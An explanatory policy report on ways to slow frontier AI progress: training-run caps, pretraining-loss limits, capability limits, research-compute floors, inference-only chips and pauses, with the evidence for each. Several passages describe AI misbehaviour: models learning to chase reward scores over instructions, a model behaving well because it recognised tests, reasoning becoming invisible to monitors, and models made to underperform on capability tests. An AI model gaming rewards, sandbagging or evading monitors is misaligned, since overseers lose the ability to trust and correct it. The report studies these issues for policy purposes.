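Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same algorithms and data, and it averaged 0.168 across the LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Using this k to calculate b for every other model shows that b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. That has the same effect on capability as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

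The plausible range runs from no gain to fiftyfold, mostly because k is uncertain. LLaMA and Llama 2 imply gains of about fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold. Sixfold is a reasonable single guess, but a legislator who sets a cap accepts that a hundredfold gap might close in 14 months or might never close.

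Efficiency may also start to improve faster while the cap is in force. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, which suggests this could happen. If AI labour made efficiency compound twice as fast, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold and the cap would last half as long. This is only an illustration, because METR measured all progress and not efficiency alone, but it shows that the third premise may be too favourable to caps.

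### Gains that appear only at large scale

Other evidence suggests that caps would last longer than these estimates imply. Ho and colleagues assumed that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one, but did not have enough data to test that assumption.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested where gains in algorithmic efficiency came from. Earlier work implied that efficiency had risen about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team measured the contributions of important innovations by removing them from small models, and estimated those of others from published results. Together, these explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the remaining improvement came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads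 text one step at a time, grows with compute.

A hundredfold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5-fold a year. If a law had held every developer to very small models during that period, a hundredfold gap would have lasted the whole eleven years. But any cap proposed today would allow runs vastly larger than those in the experiments, and at that size developers already get the transformer's full advantage. The finding therefore supports the case for caps only if the next important methods also need more compute than the cap permits, and nobody knows whether they will.

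Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted past innovations along these lines. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only in large runs. They measure the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs / compute the new method needs for the same performance

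In the paper that introduced the transformer, the best older model for English-to-French translation took 7.7 × 10^19 operations to train. A small transformer did about as well with 3.3 × 10^18, a gain of more than twentyfold. Sanderson and colleagues class the transformer as compute-dependent, along with mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialized sub-networks. Their compute-independent advances include FlashAttention, a faster way of doing the same calculation, and rotary embeddings, a way of encoding word order.

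Sanderson and colleagues trained models at two sizes with nanoGPT, a small open-source program for building language models. Together, the compute-independent methods produced a gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and left the larger ones about level with the baseline. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware would slow progress but could not prevent all of it.

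The experiment is too small to settle much more than that. The compute-dependent methods did not beat the baseline at either size, so their supposed benefit at large scale is an extrapolation from two points. The runs were also far below any cap now under discussion. The historical comparisons are rough too, because they don't account for differences in training data. The results show that a developer under a tight cap would still have something to improve, but they don't give the rate of improvement, which the formula requires.

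### Whether capped developers could still find better methods

Researchers have to run experiments to discover better methods, so a strict enough limit on compute might slow this progress. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how strict the limit would have to be. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each, he used the original publication to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

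Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under two severe limits. One limited researchers to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, which is tens of thousands of times fewer than 10^26. The other limited them to eight Nvidia H100 chips, which would fit in a single server. Each limit would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight older chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be checked without training a full model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model across many chips, needed a cluster equal to about 50 H100s.

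These limits are much stricter than a training-run cap because they apply to all of a researcher's experiments, not to one large run. A developer under an ordinary cap could do any number of experiments below it, and could run them on the chips that a larger run would have used. Barnett's result is therefore strong evidence that a training-run cap alone would do little to hinder the search for better methods.

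Barnett's study is weaker evidence about limits on research as a whole. He counted only published, successful experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests at full scale. He also gave every innovation equal weight, so the half that a limit blocked could have been worth more than the half it allowed. The experiments also use about 2.5 times as many operations each year. On that trend, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 10^24 operations and 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks limits near those levels might slow progress. But researchers short of compute would economize and look for methods suited to small runs.

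### Counting operations

The erosion argument rests on the assumption that the number of operations is a good measure of a run's size, even if not of its result. Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 cast doubt on that. Most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations, so a cap at that level would hardly have affected the company. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer that placed no limit on its research could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run.

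Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers use it for experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training material written by other models). A cap on single runs misses most of this compute. A developer can use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and the smaller model's run will look modest unless the law counts the compute used for both.

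Regulators have received opposite advice about where to set their existing thresholds. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the EU's from 10^25 to 10^26 because ordinary runs have grown, whereas Anthropic wants the American one lowered to 10^25. According to IT之家, McCandlish says the higher threshold left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. McCandlish also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, since the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes Anthropic's advice more credible, though a reporting duty burdens a company far less than a ban would.

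A cap also requires someone to count the operations. The EU and the United States have relied on developers' own figures, and Ansari finds no independent way to check them in either place. Cloud companies already hold useful billing records, and software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power and network use with 95% accuracy when nobody is trying to hide it. Tamper-resistant chips that count operations would be much harder to evade. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop these chips and another four years to install enough of them. With sixfold gains each year, a hundredfold gap would close at least three years before enough chips were installed.

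### The case for limiting loss

The erosion argument's second premise does not hold for Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss. A better pretraining method lowers the model's loss, so the improvement counts towards the limit no matter how few operations the run took.

In his post for OpenAI, Pachocki gives further reasons for using loss as the measure. Benchmarks test only the skills that somebody thought to include, whereas models have repeatedly gained abilities that nobody predicted as their loss fell. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, when the model can't yet act on much of what it has learned. And loss works the same way as a measure whether people or AI systems did the research. Pachocki is especially worried about research done by AI, which he thinks could produce so many pretraining discoveries so quickly, as soon as 2027, that work on alignment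 and monitoring couldn't keep up.

He expects another set of transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would keep loss above the first limit until they had, for example, found a replacement for today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. They would then set the next limit.

Such a limit would affect developers almost at once. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the recent rate, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. That rate is uncertain, since the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is partly an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this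 but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text.

A common limit would also require companies to measure loss on the same test. Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 for the first Claude down to 0.225, far below OpenAI's, because each company uses its own text and units. This problem looks solvable, since Microsoft obtained OpenAI's test set and scored its MAI-2 Base model at 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring bits per byte of text, which would allow comparison between models that split words differently.

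### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in it as a limit. One is its blindness to reinforcement learning, which the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 exposed. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes his explanation that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A limit needs the upper bound. 机器之心 gives Anthropic's own figures, with capability on the company's version of the Epoch index:

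| Model | Pretraining loss (Anthropic's units) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

One of the two Sonnets scored more than ten points higher than the other at the same loss, which supports Kaplan's view. The 2026 models fit Pachocki's view better, because lower loss has mostly come with higher capability. Even among these models, a loss limit of 0.240 would have stopped the August model and allowed Opus 5.5, which scored higher. That mismatch is small, though, compared with the twelve-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3.

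Kaplan also objects that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or use a format that differs from the test text. None of this has to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for low loss. Lowering a capability score, by contrast, means selling a worse product or lying about it. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside auditors with access similar to an employee's. These auditors could look for such tricks, but they would struggle to prove that an unusual learning-rate schedule was evasion and not an honest engineering choice.

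The last objection is that a loss limit would push developers towards the more dangerous method of putting a smaller pretrained model through much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in how one awards points can teach a model to chase scores at the expense of its instructions. Larger pretrained models seem to learn good behaviour more reliably. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

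That evidence is thin, because it covers four models from one company and Kaplan admits that Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, so it may have behaved well because it detected them. Evidence also supports Pachocki's opposite worry. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

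### Limiting capability itself

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but rely more on tests of the finished model. A limit on capability does not weaken as methods improve, because it applies to the result, however the developer achieved it. But it takes effect late, because nobody can test a model until it exists.

| What the law limits | When the developer knows the figure | Progress the limit misses | Easiest way around it |
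|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in one run | Before the run | Better methods of every kind | Move work into other runs |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Make the measured loss worse |
| Capability score | After training | Skills that the tests leave out | Hide ability during tests |

The limits fail in different ways, which is a good reason to combine them. A developer that moved its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning would escape a loss limit but would run into a limit on capability scores. One that hid a model's ability during tests would still have to explain a very low loss. But regulators would have to agree on three numbers and update them as models and tests change.

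### Caps that fall over time

Defenders of operation caps have a more direct reply to the erosion argument, which is to lower the cap as efficiency rises. If the legal maximum falls by a factor d every year, the formula becomes:

t = ln(gap) / ln(yearly gain / d)

If the cap falls as fast as efficiency rises, effective compute under it stays constant and the gap never closes. A cap that falls more slowly still makes the gap last longer. If legislators plan for threefold efficiency gains a year and the true figure is sixfold, a hundredfold gap lasts about 6.6 years, compared with 2.6 under a fixed cap.

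The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, published a detailed design of this kind in 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires developers to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 before they begin. It also bans post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, above 10^23 operations. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must keep it in a registered facility that inspectors can monitor. An international body could change the thresholds as methods improve. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training. The agreement as a whole goes well beyond a limited restriction, because the institute wants to stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as it remains dangerous. However, its caps could form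 part of a more limited law.

The thresholds address several of the objections. A separate limit on post-training keeps developers from evading the cap by shifting to post-training, as Kaplan expects them to do when a law restricts only pretraining. The limit on chips also makes the limit on runs harder to evade. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so an unregistered cluster of 16 would need about two years at full speed to reach 10^24 operations.

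That protection weakens as the cap falls. The same 16 chips could reach 10^23 operations in about ten weeks and 10^22 in about a week, so the body would have to register ever smaller clusters. With sixfold yearly gains, keeping effective compute constant would lower the cap from 10^24 to about 1.3 × 10^20 within five years. That is about three times the compute used in the original transformer experiments, so many university researchers would need permission for routine work, and inspectors would have to look for hardware that fits in an office. A falling cap can delay AI for much longer than a fixed one, but it does so by covering more people each year.

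The draft would restrict research to slow that process, because the cap has to fall only as fast as methods improve. If the restrictions reduced the yearly gain from better methods from threefold to 1.5-fold, a hundredfold gap would take 11.4 years to close instead of 4.2, even under a fixed cap. Making the cap ten times stricter, with gains still at threefold, would add only about two years.

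## Limits on the computing power used for AI research

A government that wants to slow the development of better AI methods can limit research compute, meaning all the computing power a developer uses for experiments and training. This total is much larger than what the largest training run uses. The Chinese company DeepSeek said that training its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, but Gregory Allen explained in testimony to Congress that this figure covered only the final, successful pretraining run. DeepSeek had already run hundreds of experiments to learn how to train the model. A cap on the size of a single training run lets such experiments continue, while a limit on research compute makes the developer divide its computing power among experiments, training and the AI agents that help with both.

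### Labour and compute as inputs to research

The simplest model of AI research treats it as a product of two inputs:

pace of algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5

Both inputs are measured as multiples of today's amounts, so today's pace is 1. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace, while doubling only one raises it by about 41%.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has used this model to estimate the effect of a fivefold cut in compute. While humans do the research, the cut leaves labour unchanged. Algorithmic progress falls to (1/5)^0.5, or about 0.45, of its previous pace, making it about 2.2 times slower. Once AI systems do the research, the cut reduces labour too, because AI researchers run on the same chips. Greenblatt estimates that progress would then be about 3.5 times slower, which the formula gives if effective labour falls about two and a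 half times. If labour also fell fivefold, progress would be five times slower, but labour could well fall by less than compute, since fewer AI researchers would duplicate less of each other's work.

A slowdown of this size would keep a cap on training runs effective for much longer. With methods improving sixfold a year, developers close a hundredfold gap in about 2.6 years. That would take 5.7 years if progress were 2.2 times slower, and nine years if it were 3.5 times slower.

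These results depend heavily on the exponent. A fivefold cut in compute would slow human researchers by a factor of 1.6 if the exponent for compute were 0.3, and by a factor of 3.1 if it were 0.7. In July, METR (2026) guessed that Anthropic's overall research would go twice as fast once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. That implies an exponent of about 0.55 for labour, close to Greenblatt's. Barnett's study of past innovations suggests that the exponent for compute may be lower, though the failed experiments it left out may have used most of the compute.

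The model also assumes that the exponents stay the same however large the cut is. A company that loses a fifth of its compute can drop its least promising experiments, but one that loses four-fifths may have to give up essential ones.

### When compute grows more slowly

Greenblatt's example concerns a sudden cut, but limits could instead slow the growth of research compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how slower growth would affect METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. The horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's research compute also grew exponentially.

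In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency improves according to

yearly growth in efficiency ∝ (experiment compute)^λ / (efficiency)^β

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as methods improve. If compute grows at a steady rate, these two effects balance, and efficiency also grows at a steady rate, equal to λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. The growth rates of training compute, efficiency and the time horizon are therefore all proportional to the growth rate of total research compute, so halving that rate halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

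Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Models within a family share algorithms but differ in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line, and a single slope fitted both families well. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, but less after correcting for how efficiently developers had trained them. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive because it covered only two families.

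They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the model, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth has slowed. Progress has sped up since the study, so its dates are less useful than its finding that delays accumulate.

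A sudden cut, by contrast, causes a fixed delay in this model. If research compute falls fivefold and then resumes growing fourfold a year, it regains its old level after about 14 months. The developer ends up about 14 months behind its original path but grows as fast as before. The slowdown that Greenblatt calculates therefore lasts only while the law keeps compute down.

The weakest assumption is that experiments are the only input to better methods. An appendix adds researchers' labour, and the result then depends on how fast that labour grows. Suppose that λ and β are equal, that research depends equally on labour and compute, and that both have been growing at the same rate. Halving the growth of compute alone would then slow the time horizon's growth by 37.5% instead of 50%. If labour also began to grow twice as fast, as it could if AI systems supplied the extra labour, the slowdown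 would be only 12.5%.

### How much of the research AI already does

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence on this question. METR's investigators worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which METR considers very uncertain.

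METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up in progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This counts against the main version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which progress can't speed up unless compute growth does. The version that includes labour fits METR's finding better. However, compute for experiments might have grown faster than compute for training, and outsiders can't check because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

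Most of the speed-up came from AI assisting human researchers. METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish notes in a response reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. Under the square-root formula, 12 times the labour would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, well above what METR measured. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees answered with little thought and one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company.

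The measured doubling could also be misleading, because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, where AI may have improved most, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR found no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion. The conclusion is also about the compute Anthropic expects to have, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if a government took most of that compute away.

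Anthropic's research today falls between Greenblatt's two cases. People still direct it, but a cut in compute would also reduce the AI labour they rely on. As AI does more of the work, the effect of a fivefold cut should get closer to his higher figure.

### Whether abundant AI labour could replace compute

If AI can supply almost unlimited research labour, a company might make up for lost compute by putting more thought into each experiment. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers how far this could go in a feedback loop where AI improves AI algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. The main objection to the idea of such a loop is that a shortage of chips for experiments would hold it back.

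Forethought uses a more general version of the labour-and-compute model:

pace = (0.5 × compute^ρ + 0.5 × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula reduces to the square-root one, in which more labour always helps. If ρ is negative, progress has a maximum speed, however much labour is added. Economists' estimates for labour and capital in other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. At −0.4, a figure from American manufacturing, even unlimited labour would make AI research only about six times as fast as today.

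Forethought gives several reasons why these estimates may not apply to AI. Economists usually observe the ratio of labour to capital varying about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour many thousands of times. Their data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter. Eight AI researchers surveyed by forecasters guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Better algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. For a decade, the world has been able to run fewer and fewer experiments close in size to the largest training runs, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This counts against the objection that only experiments of that size matter.

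Forethought concludes that ρ, which measures how easily research labor can substitute for compute, is probably between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a shortage of compute would hold back AI-driven research only at a late stage. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware. The estimate rests largely on judgments about what superhuman researchers could do, and Forethought describes the work as a rough note.

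The value of ρ also determines how well a limit on research compute would work. The formula gives these results if labour rises to 1,000 times today's level:

| ρ | Fastest possible pace with today's compute | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | The same after a fivefold cut in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No maximum | 32 | 14 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 10 | 2.8 |
| −0.4 | About 6 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| −1 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

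If ρ is −0.4, a fivefold cut cancels the whole acceleration. If ρ is zero, research still goes 14 times as fast as today after the same cut. A limit on research compute is thus most effective if compute is a severe bottleneck, but a runaway acceleration is also less likely in that case. The table somewhat understates the limit's effect because it holds labour constant, whereas a cut would also reduce the number of AI researchers a company could run.

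### The AI Futures Project's model and milestones

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts such an acceleration in detail. It predicts when AI will reach milestones such as Automated Coder, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (which outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks), and superintelligence (which is much better than the best humans at virtually all these tasks). In the model, the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence depends mainly on how quickly AI gains research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

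Critics doubt that a model with so many uncertain parts can produce a useful date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and uses only eight in its own model. One of the 33, which governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the forecast for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The group behind the AI Futures Model shortened its forecasts after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi thinks the change is in the right direction but puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

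The model's ratios may be more reliable than its dates for estimating the effect of a limit on compute. Simulations with a modified version of the model compare two companies that reach a milestone together. One then keeps all its compute, and the other keeps a tenth. The second company takes about six times as long to reach the next milestone, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the cut comes two years before Automated Coder, it takes about five times as long.

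The cut doesn't make progress ten times slower because the company keeps its best model and continues to find better methods. It doesn't leave progress almost unaffected either, because the company must spend compute on training to turn a new method into a better model. Progress falls tenfold at first and then partly recovers as better methods raise the value of each new training operation. In the long run,

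slowdown = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

where r is how many times slower research goes at a given level of efficiency, and β is again how quickly ideas get harder to find. If ideas never got harder, β would be zero and the slowdown would equal r. If they got harder extremely fast, the slowdown would approach the full tenfold. With the square-root formula, r is about 3.2, and setting β to 1 gives a slowdown of about 5.6.

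The true slowdown could be greater than calculated. The calculation assumes that the company can keep improving one model indefinitely, but real developers sometimes have to start over, which would take much longer with a tenth of the compute. It also assumes that both companies stop adding chips, while a real company without the limit would keep buying them.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

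The AI Futures Project's compute floors would produce a cut of roughly this kind. They reserve at least 70% of a company's compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. The group assumes that the safety research will advance capability about as much as an extra 5% of compute would, so the effective share is about 10%. That is a fivefold cut for a company that had been using half its compute for research. If AI did the research, Greenblatt's estimate implies that 18 months of work would take about five years. The group would apply the floors in full around Automated Coder, though some members would start now.

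That figure holds only if the company's total compute stays the same, but the floors restrict shares of compute, not amounts. If total compute grew 3.3-fold a year, research compute would recover from a fivefold cut in about 16 months. The group proposes that regulators measure capability, for example with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjust the shares when progress is too fast. Regulators would need to do so often, and a share that starts at 5% leaves little room for further cuts.

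The AI Futures Project concedes that companies could get around the floors. A company could sell computing time to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data, then buy the data back. It could also train on its customers' conversations. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. Auditors with the same access as a trusted employee would check that customer use was genuine. If no auditors were available, whistleblower protection combined with harsh penalties might be enough. Companies could also make their models perform badly on capability tests so that regulators saw no need to tighten the floors. The group thinks auditors could detect this by training the models further on research tasks and by having AI review the company's work.

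Even a rule that reserved all compute for customers would leave gaps. Companies could generate large amounts of training data before the rule took effect, and their engineers could keep making models cheaper to run.

If companies must publish everything they do with the safety share, they will be reluctant to use their best code there, and the research may not apply to their real models. The group would start with a minimum share of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent it all on capability. Regulators would allow some redactions and raise the minimum once the arrangement was producing useful safety work.

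A more basic weakness of constant shares is that they gain most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety research. Its rule that only older models may assist with AI research slows progress less at first and more at high capability. The group thinks a limit on risk itself could work better still. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below a set level, perhaps 1% a month. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. Shares of compute are cruder but harder to manipulate in these ways.

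Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a less restrictive approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Governments would first define when automated AI research becomes seriously dangerous. Companies past that point would get incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to safer automation or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are unsure whether even this would do more good than harm. The proposal would leave more ordinary research untouched than the floors do, but regulators would have to tell risky research from safe research, which the floors are meant to avoid.

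ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less of their lead over China than people expect, because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. This is reassuring for anyone worried about that lead, but it also means that a modest cut in research compute would cause only a modest delay.

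### Chips that cannot train new models

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, many of them at Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford, published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", which would build the limit into the hardware. Manufacturers worldwide would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training. Three of the researchers write in Mint that governments would then phase out the older chips. The plan comes close to a general halt, since nobody could train new frontier models while it lasted, but it is meant to end after about ten years.

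The philosopher Wesley Holliday explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training requires certain operations that inference does not. A chip that restricts those operations could still run trained models efficiently for users. Engineers could go further and build an approved model's parameters into the chip. Such chips exist but sell poorly because new models soon make them obsolete, a problem that a pause in training would remove.

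The plan relies on a few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it gets its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. A cheating country would also need hundreds of thousands of chips capable of training AI, for months or years, to go well beyond today's most advanced systems, and would have to pretend it was using them for something else.

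*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and estimates that development would take one to four years. Engineers could probably adapt some of today's inference chips for training without much effort, and one blogger has described doing so with Amazon's Inferentia. Designers would therefore have to make new chips deliberately bad at training, and skilled people would try to overcome the restriction. Reinforcement learning is another difficulty because much of it consists of running a model on tasks, which is inference. Chips with fixed model parameters would be little use for this, since the model changes during training, but more flexible inference chips could do a large part of the work.

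The researchers also admit that countries might not keep to the pause without a thorough count of the chips they already have that can train AI. They add that today's leading developers could become protected monopolists unless governments regulated them.

How long the pause could last depends on how fast training methods improve. If they improved threefold a year for ten years, a cheat could train the same model at the end with 59,000 times less compute than at the start. At 1.5-fold a year, it would take only 58 times less. A ten-year pause is therefore much more realistic if taking away training chips also slows research. The square-root formula suggests that it would, because researchers would have few chips for experiments. But inference-only chips could still run many automated researchers, which could make up for part of the loss if Forethought is right about ρ. The plan also allows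 internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips openly. Experiments there might uncover more efficient training methods, which would shorten the pause, unless the supervisors also controlled what researchers could study and publish.

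## Delays, pauses and waiting periods

A limit on compute restricts how much developers may do, while a delay restricts when they may do it. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their work in 2026, and headlines usually called this a pause. But a company can delay one training run, pause all research that makes models more capable, hold back a finished model from customers, or wait before using a new model to help build the next one. These affect different parts of development:

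| Kind of delay | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a training run | One large run | Experiments, smaller runs and further training of existing models |
| Pausing all capability research | Large runs, experiments and AI help with either | Sales of existing models, and safety research if the rules exempt it |
| Holding back a release | Customers' use of a finished model | All research, including research that uses the new model |
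| Waiting period | Use of a new model to build its successors | Research with older models, and sales of the new one |

A company that delays one training run can use the spare chips for experiments, so its researchers can keep finding better methods. Only a pause on all capability research stops both the large runs and the search for better methods.

Holding back a release hardly slows research, because the developer's own staff can still use the model, so ChinaTalk does not count it as pacing. It can still reduce the developer's lead. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's view that this probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

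A waiting period has nearly the opposite effect, because the developer may sell the new model at once but may not build on it until the period ends. The public could therefore get a model before the company's own AI researchers do. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage because it gives society more time to respond.

### Calls for a full pause

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, but no major developer stopped. A six-month pause might have changed little even if developers had complied. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so the leading developer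 may have had no such training to stop.

In June 2026, Anthropic would support a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier", in several countries, stopped on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). In his November essay, Amodei gave three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. thezvi complains that Amodei has still not said whether he would want a pause that included every country.

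In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls for the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

### The overhang objection

The main technical objection to any pause is that chips and methods accumulate while it lasts, and developers use them all at once when it ends. *Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, calls this stored potential an overhang, meaning how far leading developers could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they were allowed to. A restriction leads to a burst of progress only if it ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and only if they can then catch up with where they would have been without it.

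Suppose a government stops large training runs for the whole of 2028. If developers catch up as soon as the pause ends, a milestone due in July 2028 arrives six months late, in January 2029, but one due in July 2029 arrives on time. If progress resumes at its old rate, both arrive a year late. Catching up is worse because later milestones are not delayed and a year of progress happens in a very short time, which would leave safety researchers little chance to study each level of capability before the next one arrived.

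AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two cases but does not know where. It suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if it had been trained with the same amount of compute in 2018. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a run four years before GPT-4's would have had only about an eightieth of the effective compute. Chips alone are therefore not enough to catch up, and a lot depends on whether researchers may keep working on methods during the pause.

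A pause on large training runs leaves a smaller overhang if it also stops research on training methods. For example, if the chip capacity available for the largest runs grows fourfold a year and training methods become three times as efficient, the first run after a one-year ban on large runs could have 12 times the effective compute of the last run before it. If the ban also stopped research on methods, the first run could have four times as much.

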